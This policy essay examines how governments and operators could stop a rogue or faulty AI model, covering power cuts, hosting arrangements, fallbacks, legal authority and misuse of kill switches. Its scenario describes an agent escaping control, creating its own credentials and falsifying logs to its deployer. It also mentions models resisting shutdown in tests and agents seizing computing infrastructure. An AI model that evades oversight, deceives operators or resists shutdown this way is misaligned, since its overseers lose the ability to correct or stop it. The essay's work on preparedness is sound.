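*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) found that if the US government concluded that an AI system had escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state officials could currently cut its power lawfully and fast enough. Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published the study on 28 October.

The study covers places in the United States where leading models are in active use. It examines loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous system. It leaves out criminal misuse and ordinary malfunctions, such as the grid company's mistimed batteries, because in those cases the government can order the owner to act.

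Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six responses because it is the least precise and most costly. The earlier ones are detecting the problem, withdrawing credentials and network access voluntarily, having the developer stop the model, having the data centre stop it, and forcing network companies to disconnect it. A government would want to cut the power only if all of these had failed. They might fail because the developer is unwilling or unable to act, because the model has turned the developer's monitoring and credentials against the developer, or because people take too long to agree that they have lost control.

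The study argues against treating several simultaneous failures as an unlikely coincidence, because a capable system trying to keep running could cause them all by deceiving or pressuring the people who might stop it. This is a good argument about a hostile system, but it has little bearing on accidents, in which nothing is trying to make the safeguards fail.

#### The scenario

The system in the example is deliberately only moderately dangerous, since officials facing a threat to civilisation might quickly set legal obstacles aside. A medium-sized firm licenses a leading closed-weight model and adapts it for commercial cyber operations. The agent runs on leased capacity in a colocation data centre. The licence limits what the firm may build and sell, but gives the original developer no control over the adapted agent or its hardware.

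Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorised access to a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates more credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It also starts extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders. Throughout, it gives the firm false logs, and the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong.

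No developer can shut the model down in this case, and revoking the known credentials would leave others active. The obvious remaining step is for the data centre to turn off the machines. Colgan and colleagues warn that the data centre's operator might be unwilling, unreachable or compromised. That is possible, but a company shown good evidence that its machines were being used to attack hospitals would have strong reasons to cooperate. The case for a compulsory power cut rests on the few situations in which the company would not cooperate.

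#### Five ways a power cut could fail

The study identifies five failure modes, including the difficulty of finding the agent's hardware, on-site backup power, and uncertainty about the law and which institution should act.

Finding the hardware may be hard because running a model takes far less computing power than training it. The sites that could run a dangerous system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it. An agent may also use computers outside the United States, which an American utility cannot disconnect.

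Backup power is the clearest physical obstacle. Data centres use batteries for the first moments of an outage and generators for the following hours or days. Colgan and colleagues report two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after their grid connection was severed. Some new AI data centres also generate much of their own electricity, so losing the grid would affect them even less.

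Many data centres can disconnect from the grid suddenly and at the same time. *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds* (Owens, 2026) describes how Virginia's grid lost more than 3 gigawatts of data-centre demand, and the Union of Concerned Scientists cites an earlier Virginia event involving 1.5 gigawatts. The grid then has to absorb a sudden surplus of electricity, so an order to disconnect a very large site could create a problem for the engineers it was meant to help.

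The Energy Secretary had already relied on backup power before his May order for PJM. During a winter storm in January 2026, according to Luke and Harrison, he let grid operators tell data centres to switch to their own generators. To stop a model, an official would have to stop those generators too, either by sending someone to the site or by persuading the people already there.

#### What the law allows

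American electricity law is written for electrical emergencies. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that the rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a computation in one building that harms people thousands of miles away. Utilities can generally disconnect a customer whose equipment endangers the network, but a data centre running a dangerous agent may pose no danger to the network.

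The Spokesman-Review reported in August 2025 that Texas regulators were working out when and how power could be cut to data centres under a new state law, which is meant for times when electricity demand exceeds supply. The law could leave utilities with tested procedures for disconnecting large sites. Those procedures would be useful in an AI emergency, but the law would not give anyone the authority to use them for that purpose.

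If the companies involved refuse to act, the government's realistic option is to go to court, according to Colgan and colleagues. American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases, but government lawyers need a legal claim, a named defendant and enough evidence to persuade the judge. In the study's scenario, the evidence would include logs that the agent had falsified. Heatmap notes that the agent might copy itself elsewhere during the delay.

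The finding seems right for most cases. In a grid security emergency, the Energy Secretary might try the untested argument that the data centre is a "user" of the high-voltage grid. A utility might also agree to an urgent official request and argue about liability later. But Colgan and colleagues are asking what authorities can count on, and neither possibility is reliable.

They criticise current policy for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would do it. That is a fair criticism of most of the American debate about emergency orders, but less so of Britain's new clause 12, which includes preparation duties for data centres.

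### Four ways of hosting the same model

Whether a shutdown order works depends heavily on where the model runs and who controls it. The following cases all use the faulty update from the January example.

#### Only the developer serves the model

A single order to the developer can work very well here because any change the developer makes reaches all forty operators at once. In June, Anthropic disabled two models within hours without having planned for it. A developer that had rehearsed the procedure could probably do it in minutes.

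Stopping the service does not destroy the model. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that developers usually train a model using many copies of its weights on different machines, and save many versions along the way. The weights of the largest open models take up about 1 terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Surviving copies don't matter if the problem is a faulty battery schedule, because the grid company only needs the model to stop giving instructions. They matter a great deal if the government fears what the model could do in the wrong hands, since a thief or a determined insider could start it again.

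#### Several cloud companies run copies

Many developers also offer their models through other companies' clouds, so an order to close one data centre might have no visible effect. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds* explains that important applications are designed to survive the loss of a site. Traffic moves to another region, backup copies start and queued tasks continue. This keeps the grid company's systems running if a data centre floods, but it can also keep a faulty model running after a minister orders the site closed.

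The order therefore has to name the model and version, and reach everyone who runs that version. The developer may be able to withdraw it from every cloud if it manages those copies itself. If the cloud companies or their customers manage the copies, officials need a list of who runs them. The Pentagon case showed that a developer may have no control over a copy it has supplied to someone else.

The grid company's own software can cause a similar problem. If it automatically tries a second cloud when the first stops responding, it may reconnect the batteries to the same faulty version of the model within seconds. The engineers would need to disable that rule as well, or remove the battery tool. Removing the tool works no matter how many clouds run the model.

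#### The model runs abroad

A government's control over the company matters more than where the machines are. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June, users worldwide lost access. If an American developer serves the British grid company from Ireland, an American order could stop the model, but the British government could not stop it by closing a data centre in the UK.

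Hosting an AI application locally does not necessarily put its model within reach of a shutdown order. TechRadar gives the example of a European company that moves its AI application to a data centre in Frankfurt. The application may still send its queries to a model in another country and rely on identity checks in a third. Turning off the Frankfurt machines would stop the application but not the model.

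British ministers would have to fall back on ordering each of the forty operators to disconnect the model. Telling internet providers to block the developer's addresses would be faster if many operators were slow to respond. But cloud services often share addresses among many customers, so the block could cut off other customers too, and a company with a private connection or an office abroad might bypass it without meaning to.

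#### The grid company runs an open-weight model

A shutdown order is easiest to carry out when the model runs at a single site. The grid company's engineers can turn off the server or remove its access to the batteries without outside help.

Stopping the model everywhere is practically impossible. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, according to Barnett, but a cluster of a few chips can run it. Thousands of people may also have downloaded the weights. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

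If each of the forty operators in the January example had installed the same faulty update on its own servers, the government would have to find and warn all of them, and there might be no list. The developer might not know who they were either, because downloading an open-weight model does not usually create a continuing relationship.

#### Systems that have spread further

A system that copied itself onto thousands of personal computers would be harder to stop than any of these cases. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis consider it relatively straightforward to shut down AI confined to data centres, but tracking a system across home computers or a botnet (a network of machines that an attacker secretly controls) could be effectively impossible. They suggest further research into last resorts such as shutting down parts of the power grid and using electromagnetic pulses to disable electronics over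 a wide area.

Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined electromagnetic pulses, a global internet shutdown and specialised AI tools built to counter a rogue system. Such extreme measures are unlikely to work reliably against a system that has spread widely. Barnett notes that shielding could protect some data centres from a pulse. Ordinary hospitals and substations would have less protection, so a pulse might destroy the services it was meant to save and still leave some copies of the system running.

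No such system is known to have spread in this way. The possibility is a reason to act early, while there are few copies, but a weak argument for giving a minister a switch that would probably no longer work by the time anyone wanted to use it.

### What preparation would change

Much of the delay in an emergency comes from questions that people could have answered months before. Feldgoise and colleagues raise two of them, how to contact whoever controls a measure and how to verify that it worked. An official who starts asking at five o'clock on the January evening may not have answers before the power fails at seven.

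The grid company should start with an inventory of the models it uses, where they run, what they can control and which credentials they hold. A-Team Insight recommends also mapping the connections between systems, so that staff can isolate a risky one without disabling others that share its equipment. The developer and its cloud partners need a matching record of where each version runs. The government needs at least a list of which essential services depend on which models. On the evening of the fault in Britain, that list would probably have been more useful than any other document.

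Inventories go out of date, and agents can create accounts that nobody records. IT Brew reports that Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises organisations to give each agent workload its own identity, so that staff can limit or revoke its access through their existing cloud controls. If the battery agent shares a login with the billing software, the grid company cannot stop one without stopping the other. Another specialist suggests routing all of an agent's requests through a single gateway that checks for unusual behaviour. Engineers could also block the agent at the gateway, provided it had no way to bypass it.

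Operators also have to test whether the controls work. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposes "stand-down drills", in which an organisation tells an agent to stop and then checks that it has stopped all activity and can no longer reach any system. Agents that work together should take the test together, because the July incident showed that they can find unintended ways to communicate. The article also proposes that agents have no access to systems until they pass.

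That is a sensible rule for a control room. A drill should also check the batteries themselves, since instructions may still be waiting in a queue after the screen shows that the agent has stopped. A successful drill is good evidence about ordinary failures, such as a forgotten credential or a telephone number that no longer works, but limited evidence about an agent that is actively trying to avoid shutdown.

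Organizations other than the operator also have to do some of the preparation. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis suggest that cloud companies, financial services and online job platforms check their customers' identities more strictly, which would make it harder for an escaped agent to rent computers or earn money. They also want automatic safeguards in power grids and stock markets to stop one failure from spreading. These safeguards would protect the grid from a faulty model even if every attempt to stop it failed.

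Governments could also keep better track of the hardware. This is feasible now because most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Barnett warns that smuggling and ordinary sales are spreading chips more widely, and that more efficient methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. He recommends building location tracking into new chips and encouraging small customers to rent computing from large cloud providers instead of buying their own hardware.

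Barnett's main aim is to preserve the option of restricting AI development worldwide, and many of the proposals go far beyond what an infrastructure emergency requires. Knowing the location of every advanced chip would help find the agent in the Brown scenario. It would do almost nothing for the grid company, which already knows where its model is and needs to know what will happen when the model is disconnected. Renting from large clouds also has a drawback for infrastructure, because it makes more operators depend on the same few hosts.

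### Attacks on the shutdown mechanism

A switch that can stop a model for forty operators is an attractive target, because a criminal or hostile state that gained control of it could cut them all off at the worst moment without breaking into their networks. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opposes compulsory kill switches on cyber security grounds. Nvidia similarly argued in 2025 that kill switches built into its chips would be a gift to hackers.

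The risk that attackers could take over a shutdown control is a strong objection to a single remote control that works on every copy of a model, but a much weaker one to the controls that operators and developers already need. Every cloud company can suspend accounts, and attackers already try to steal the credentials for doing so. Requiring narrower controls gives attackers some new ways in, but it also limits the damage if they get hold of one, because someone who can only block battery requests cannot turn off a hospital's model.

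An attacker could persuade a data centre to turn off working machines without breaking into anything, by sending a forged message from a minister during a real storm. A secure line gives better protection if the recipient also has to confirm the order through a separate channel. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown would make theft of one person's credentials less dangerous, but it would also add a short delay.

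If a monitor automatically shuts down a model when it detects suspicious activity, an attacker can try to trigger a shutdown by producing that activity on purpose. An operator that relied on the model would need the automatic response to start a fallback at the same time, or a false alarm would cause the disruption an attacker wants.

The AI system could also interfere with a shutdown. Models have resisted or worked around shutdown in controlled tests. Colgan and colleagues warn that an agent might compromise the computer systems that carry a shutdown order, or falsify its records so that nobody thinks to give one. The July incident makes this less hypothetical. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November that the agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure, Hindustan Times reports.

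The best protection is to keep the means of stopping a model outside the systems the model can reach. At the grid company, this could be a physical switch that disconnects the battery controls from the office network, and a paper list of telephone numbers. An agent that had taken over every office computer could still try to deceive the engineers about whether they needed the switch, so they would also need demand and battery readings from instruments the agent cannot alter.

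## What would be lost when the model is switched off?

Senator Kennedy has compared the control in his AI Emergency Button Act to the safety shutoffs on heavy machinery and jet skis, according to NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'*. An emergency stop on a factory machine works because engineers decided in advance how the machine should come to rest, and the factory loses some output. The comparison is sound for a model whose tasks can wait, but not for one used in a grid, a hospital or a payment system, where interrupting the service can do as much harm as the original fault.

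### Which state is the safe one?

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop control that brings them "to a halt in a safe state" (quoted in RiskTemplate's *AI Kill Switch*, 2026), but someone still has to work out what that state is.

What the grid company's batteries should do without the model depends on the time of day. At five o'clock on the January evening, a battery without instructions should probably do nothing, because that saves its charge for the peak. At seven, the batteries might be supplying 200 megawatts. If they stopped suddenly, other sources would have to replace that power within seconds, when the grid has the least to spare. Each battery could more safely follow a simple fixed rule based on the grid's frequency, but only if engineers had installed the rule beforehand.

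A bank that loses its fraud-detection model can either let every payment through unchecked, which helps thieves, or hold them all, which could stop people from receiving their wages. In a hospital, the loss may be hard to notice. If a model moves the most urgent scans to the top of a radiologist's list, switching it off puts the scans back in order of arrival, and a patient with a brain haemorrhage may wait behind a dozen routine cases.

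*Load-Bearing*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), contrasts a model failure at a bank, which might cause an unneeded fraud alert, with one at a utility, which might cut off power or water. The comparison is fair for single errors but understates what happens when a bank loses the model altogether.

A model's usual performance is also a poor guide to what an operator would lose by stopping it in a crisis. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI systems built for statistically predictable uncertainty struggle with cascading failures, in which one breakdown causes others. A model that saves a grid company money on ordinary days may therefore be worth much less in a crisis, when a minister is considering switching it off.

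### A fallback that works

CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds at which a process returns to non-AI systems, and to include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI in their incident plans. For the grid company, this means keeping the old forecasting program working and supplying it with current data on electricity demand and on every battery installed since the company stopped relying on it. If engineers last updated the program three years ago, it may start normally but produce a bad schedule.

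Staff skills are a harder part of the fallback to maintain. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook safety problems that the AI has missed. The agencies suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or the sound and vibration of a machine. Involving staff in routine decisions also keeps them in practice for an emergency.

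Pendleton and colleagues expect AI to replace human workers gradually, which would leave fewer opportunities for people to step in. A company that has cut its control room from ten engineers to four can't telephone dozens of power stations as quickly as it once could, even with a good written procedure.

*Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes real fallbacks from those that exist only on paper. With a real fallback, staff know what triggers the switch to it and who can order it, and managers have watched them run the service safely without AI. This standard is demanding but right for a control room, and a company can meet it by running one ordinary shift a month on the fallback.

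Few organisations seem prepared to work without their AI models. A survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks found that 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active AI agent in real time, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*. Kiteworks sells security products, and its survey covered businesses in general, not critical infrastructure specifically. But an organisation that has never practised stopping an agent has probably not practised working without it either.

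### How much depends on how few suppliers

The best figures on dependence come from finance. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey of 196 British firms in October 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 86% use AI. Outside suppliers provide 53% of the AI systems firms consider most important. The three largest suppliers of hosted models account for 54% of the relationships firms reported with such suppliers. The equivalent figure for the three largest cloud companies is 79%.

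In the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the equivalent shares were 44% for models and 73% for cloud. The trend is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed between surveys, as The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) points out. Most of the detailed findings also come from only 105 firms.

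These shares count relationships, which can involve anything from a drafting tool to a payment system. Lewis Silkin adds that 80% of firms had deployed AI agents but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Most agents recommend actions that people then carry out, so losing one of these would slow a bank down without stopping its payments. A greater worry is that many firms called their cloud suppliers both highly critical and difficult to replace, yet only a minority had tested a plan for leaving them.

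In a worldwide survey of finance, Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) found a similar pattern, with 76% of industry respondents using OpenAI's models, 57% Google's and 35% Anthropic's. The figures total more than 100% because many organisations use several suppliers, which should make it easier to replace one. Large banks have also been spreading their work across suppliers. OpenAI's models supported roughly half of their disclosed AI uses in mid-2024 and about a third by the end of 2025, according to Banking Exchange's *Banks Reduce Reliance on OpenAI Models, Analysis Reveals*.

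Using several model suppliers protects a bank less if the suppliers share a host. The three largest cloud companies serve more than 80% of the industry respondents in the Cambridge survey. Models from rival developers may run in the same data centre, so an order to close it could cut off both a bank's main model and its substitute.

An American Medical Association survey found that 81% of physicians use AI, according to *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026). That includes software that writes up notes, so the figure gives little idea of how many patients would be at risk without AI. Adoption figures can be misleading in other sectors too. A European Central Bank study found that around 70% of euro-area firms used AI in 2025, but only 7% described their use as significant, according to *Euro area firms embrace AI but deep adoption still limited* (Cyprus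 Mail, 2026). Transport was among the sectors that lagged behind.

Comparable figures for electricity and water are hard to find. Pendleton and colleagues describe AI as becoming essential to managing the American grid. That may well be true, but a minister would need to know which companies depend on which model, and for what.

### What past outages show

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed appointments. CrowdStrike withdrew the update in under 90 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand, which took days. The insurance firm Parametrix, whose estimate Allianz Commercial (2026) cites, estimated that the outage cost America's 500 largest companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover between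 $0.54 billion and $1.08 billion. The estimate was published within a week and excludes smaller companies and organisations outside the US.

The Amazon Web Services outage of 20 October 2025 began with a fault in the system that directs software to one of Amazon's databases in Virginia. It disrupted thousands of organisations, including British banks and the UK tax authority. Engineers fixed the original fault in about three hours, but full recovery took around 15 because other Amazon services that depended on the database had developed their own faults and backlogs.

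AI services have had many outages too, though nothing on that scale. Ookla, a company that measures internet performance, counted the days on which American users' problem reports about a service exceeded ten times its median. Across four leading AI services, it found six such days between January and March 2025 and 51 in the same months of 2026, 39 of them for Claude, according to Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026). Ookla calculated each median over the whole period, so a service that was gaining users quickly would tend to have more such days towards the end, even if it hadn't become less reliable.

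The outage of 3 September 2026 is the most relevant one for anyone planning to use a second model as a fallback. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems that afternoon, and Claude's lasted nearly three hours (Cornelißen, 2026, *Drei Stunden ohne ChatGPT, Claude und Grok*). Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026) adds Google's Gemini to the list and remarks that the world, surprisingly, did not stop. Claude failed first, Grok about 20 minutes later and ChatGPT an hour after that. This sequence is consistent with users crowding onto whichever service still worked, but also with a shared technical fault. None of the companies had published a cause by the next day.

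An ordered shutdown would be less disruptive than these events in some ways. Unlike the CrowdStrike update, it would not damage customers' computers, so an operator could reconnect soon after the order ended. If officials stopped only the model, other software in the same cloud would keep running, unlike in the Amazon outage. Officials could also warn operators and choose a quiet hour, unless the emergency was already under way.

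A shutdown order could be worse than an outage in other ways. During an outage, the supplier tries to restore the service as fast as it can. After an order, it has to wait for an official, and customers cannot know whether the wait will be hours or weeks. The June order kept Fable offline for more than two weeks. A control room can cover a three-hour loss with overtime, but a three-week loss requires extra trained people. CISA's CI Fortify programme now asks American essential services to be ready to run for weeks or months without their vendors, telecom links or cloud platforms, according to ComplexDiscovery's *CISA’s CI Fortify rewrites the disconnection playbook for critical infrastructure*.

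The $5.4 billion cost of the CrowdStrike update is a poor guide to the likely cost of switching off a model, because the update disabled whole computers, including those running check-in desks and patient records. Most organisations that lost a model would lose one tool, but their computers would still work.

### The order of disconnection and return

Isolation is meant to let an essential service keep running instead of shutting down completely, according to the American Hospital Association's (2026) account of CI Fortify. Carrying out the isolation steps in the wrong order can stop the service anyway.

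ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian government's cyber security centre, published a guide to isolation with international partners in July. It includes a plan for an imaginary electricity transmission company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the control systems.
2. Stop staff on the company's own sites from reaching them remotely.
3. Cut every connection between the control systems and the office network.
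4. Cut the less important links to other control systems, including those of other companies.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The plan is for a company under cyber attack, but it also shows what would happen to a hosted model. The grid company's model reaches the batteries through the office network, so it would lose contact with them at step three. The weather forecast probably arrives by the same route, and the old forecasting program, which is the fallback, needs it. An engineer who cut the connection without first arranging another source for the forecast would disable the model and weaken the fallback.

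Such hidden dependencies are common. The Australian guide lists login services, digital certificates and the signals that keep computers' clocks synchronised. It recommends testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because testing one alone may miss dependencies it shares with the others. It also advises companies to identify critical customers, such as military sites, and work out in advance how many megawatts those customers need. If the grid company has to run on a weaker fallback, it will then know whom to supply first.

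If the model is the only problem, the company should stop well before step five. It could start the old program, check that its schedule makes sense, cancel any battery instructions still in the queue and then remove the battery tool. If the batteries are already discharging at the wrong time, the engineers have to remove the tool first and accept a rougher changeover.

Reconnection also needs to happen in stages. Systems isolated for weeks may lack security updates, and staff may have infected them by carrying data in on USB sticks. The Australian guide lists both risks. The grid company could first let the repaired model draft schedules without acting on them, and compare its results with the old program's for a few days. It could then reconnect one battery site. Forty operators should not all reconnect in the same minute, because that would change the behaviour of every battery at once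 and could cause the kind of secondary failure that prolonged the Amazon outage.

### What happens when customers and attackers switch models

Restricting one model affects defenders more than attackers. A hospital's security team will normally obey the order, while a criminal can use a different model, a stolen account or an open-weight copy. The OT Cyber Coalition, an industry group for companies that protect industrial equipment, says in *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* that attackers already use AI to find weaknesses and target industrial controllers faster than traditional defences can respond. Its members sell such defences, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Still, the finance survey shows that many firms plan to use AI to find vulnerabilities and respond to attacks, so a sudden restriction will harm defenders more each year.

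How much defenders lose depends partly on the software around the model. British financial firms told the FCA that they get more value from the tools, data and controls around the model than from the model itself, according to Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience*. If that software is modular, a security team can switch to another model and keep most of its capability. This weakens the objection that a restriction leaves defenders helpless, although the best model may still find weaknesses that the second-best one misses.

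Substitution is riskier when the model controls equipment. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) suggests that businesses keep a backup system that can immediately switch to another model. This is good advice for a customer service desk, but the grid company's engineers have spent months learning how their model behaves in cold weather and setting limits to match. A substitute may respond differently to the same data, and nobody will have tested it against those limits. The old forecasting program is less capable but more predictable, so it is the better emergency replacement for managing the batteries.

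Darren Guccione, chief executive of Keeper Security, told ITPro that smaller companies are more likely to depend on the same leading models, while large ones can afford to use a wide range. A rural water company may have one model from one supplier, and nobody on duty who can set up a replacement.

In the longer term, foreign customers may become more reluctant to depend on models that another government can shut down. The June order fed British worries about dependence on foreign technology, which Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* treats as a matter of national security. ITPro reports that 74% of respondents to a Proton survey were worried about losing access to services, and some ranked this above ransomware. Proton is a Swiss company that sells alternatives to American services, so the exact figure deserves some caution. If customers respond by installing open-weight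 models on their own servers, the government that issued the order will have less power over them in the next emergency.

A shutdown power could also increase trust. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that a switch used too aggressively or without clear standards could cause economic harm, but that clear safeguards make organisations more willing to invest. A hospital, for example, might prefer a model with a tested emergency control to one without, provided it knew when officials would use the control and how the hospital would get its service back.

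### When waiting costs more

These losses must be weighed against the harm a dangerous model could do if left connected. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, predicts that by 2028 misconfigured AI will shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country. It recommends an override that only authorised operators can use. The prediction is a judgement, not a measured risk, but the mechanism is believable. CISA and its partners also warn that when AI directly influences equipment, a problem can escalate before staff notice it.

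In the January example, every minute of delay drains energy that the grid will need at seven. An official who waits until the cause is certain may find the batteries empty. Waiting may also give an intruder in one hospital system time to move to the next.

Narrow measures make it easier to act early. A-Team Insight warns that without good records and tested procedures, officials may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services. Removing the battery tool avoids that choice, and engineers can restore the connection quickly if the alarm was false. Isolation is less effective when the danger comes from what users can ask the model, because they can still ask it.

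### A worked example

Suppose there is a 5% chance that the grid company's faulty model will cause £10 billion of damage. The expected loss is then 5% of £10 billion, or £500 million.

A full shutdown would prevent 40% of that loss (£200 million) and cost £150 million in disruption, for a net gain of £50 million. Isolation would prevent 30% (£150 million) and cost £20 million, for a net gain of £130 million. The shutdown would protect people better, but the extra £50 million of protection would cost an extra £130 million.

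The table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, the company has no working fallback, which raises the cost of a shutdown to £400 million and of isolation to £100 million. Isolation costs less because engineers can still read the model's schedules and control the batteries themselves.

| Situation | Net gain from shutdown | Net gain from isolation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of damage | £50 million | £130 million | Isolation |
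| 0.5% chance | −£130 million | −£5 million | Neither |
| 1% chance | −£110 million | £10 million | Isolation |
| 20% chance | £650 million | £580 million | Shutdown |
| 5% chance, no fallback | −£200 million | £50 million | Isolation |

With a working fallback, isolation is the best choice for any probability between about 0.7% and 13%. The wide range is useful because nobody in a control room could reliably tell a 2% risk from a 6% one. A shutdown is better than doing nothing only above 3.75%, and better than isolation only above 13%.

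Suppose an hour's investigation would establish for certain whether the damage was coming, but would halve the share of the loss that either measure could prevent. Investigating before a shutdown would raise its expected gain from £50 million to £92.5 million, because 19 times out of 20 the company would avoid an unnecessary shutdown costing £150 million. Investigating before isolation would reduce the expected gain from £130 million to £74 million, because isolation costs so little that avoiding false alarms would not save enough to make up for the delay. On these figures, the engineers should isolate the model immediately and investigate afterwards.

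The £150 million has to include the losses of everyone who uses the model, not just the grid company. If officials had overlooked hospitals and banks that would lose another £50 million between them, the shutdown would no longer produce a net gain.

By the same calculation, the fallback is worth roughly £80 million in this emergency, because isolating the model gains £130 million with a fallback and £50 million without one. If the company expected such an emergency once in 20 years, it could justify spending about £4 million a year to keep the old program current and the engineers in practice, even before counting the fallback's use in ordinary outages.

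## Who should decide, and how could misuse be prevented?

An emergency stop can fail because nobody uses it or because somebody uses it without good reason. Perez gives an example of each. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the stop button. He died ten days later. On British trains, where any passenger can pull the alarm, one company recorded 219 deliberate false alarms in a year. A shutdown power over AI carries both risks, and a safeguard against one can worsen the other. If officials must hear from the developer before acting, they will make fewer mistakes, but the grid company may lose the two hours it has before the blackout.

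*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier and Klaassen, 2026) argues that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use an AI kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. This criticism only partly fits the American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which names the official who would give the order but has triggers ranging from one concealed action to mass deaths.

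Perez asks similar questions of any stopping power: what people can technically stop, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts. To find out what was missing in practice, Perez had two language models from rival companies classify 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nothing stopped the system. Somebody could often have intervened in cases of deepfakes, fraud and biased scoring, but lacked clear authority. For vehicles, robots and agents, the technical means were mostly missing, so a new legal power would achieve little without better controls. The two models agreed in only about 60% of incidents on whether a stop was feasible, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

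### Would officials misuse the power?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute told Reason that the power in the AI Kill Switch Act is "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop an intrusion. He is especially wary of any government power to shut off a communications technology, because an official could use it to restrict free speech.

This fear has some support, since a federal judge found that Trump administration officials had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. But they did so without a kill-switch law. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports Rozenshtein's view, based on the June order, that the US government has enormous power over leading AI models and no coherent legal standard for using it.

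The best argument for the bill is that a written process with limits would be better than a private letter sent on a Friday evening. Ted Lieu, its sponsor, says the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. But the limits would protect companies only if officials could not avoid them by going back to export controls, so Congress would have to make the new process the only lawful route to an emergency shutdown.

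Thierer also predicts a "false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's minimum instead of competing to be safer. This is a real danger if a company can comply by installing a switch and signing a form. The danger is smaller if the company has to show in a drill that it can block battery requests within minutes while its hospital customers keep their service. Competition has not produced much here, since according to Perez, none of the leading developers' safety frameworks provides for halting a model that is already running. Some people in the industry are open to rules. USA TODAY's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in September that society might eventually want them.

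Thierer also worries that American rules would put American developers at a disadvantage, because those rules do not govern Chinese systems. That objection is stronger against lengthy approvals before release than against an emergency power that officials seldom use.

CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* compares the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government plan to encrypt telephone calls while government agencies held spare keys. A researcher found a serious flaw in 1994, and the plan soon collapsed. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves the controls with the developer, so the comparison would better suit a bill that gave officials a master control.

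### The "internet kill switch" debate of 2010

In June 2010 Senators Joe Lieberman, Susan Collins and Tom Carper proposed a bill that would have let the President declare a cyber emergency. Officials could then have ordered the owners of the most important infrastructure to take emergency measures. These had to be the least disruptive measures feasible, and would have lapsed after 30 days unless the government renewed them. The sponsors argued that the bill was narrower than the wartime power over communications that presidents already had.

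Opponents called the bill an internet kill switch, and the name stuck. In January 2011 the Egyptian government cut off nearly all of the country's internet for five days during mass protests, which made the idea politically unacceptable. The senators' next version expressly barred any official from shutting down the internet, but Congress did not pass it either. *Reason* attributes the failure partly to fears for free speech and partly to concern about creating a single point of failure.

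The AI proposals raise both of those fears again, and the history suggests that a frightening name may put people off even a carefully drafted proposal. But shutting down one AI model would do less harm than shutting down the internet, because nearly everything now depends on the internet, while newspapers, telephones and rival models would still work without that model. That difference will shrink if people come to rely on a few models for news and advice.

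### How governments have used internet shutdowns

Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 deliberate internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, up from 283 in 39 countries the year before. It linked 103 of the 2024 shutdowns to armed conflict, 74 to protests, 16 to school exams and 12 to elections. Officials usually say they are protecting public order or national security, stopping false rumours or preventing cheating.

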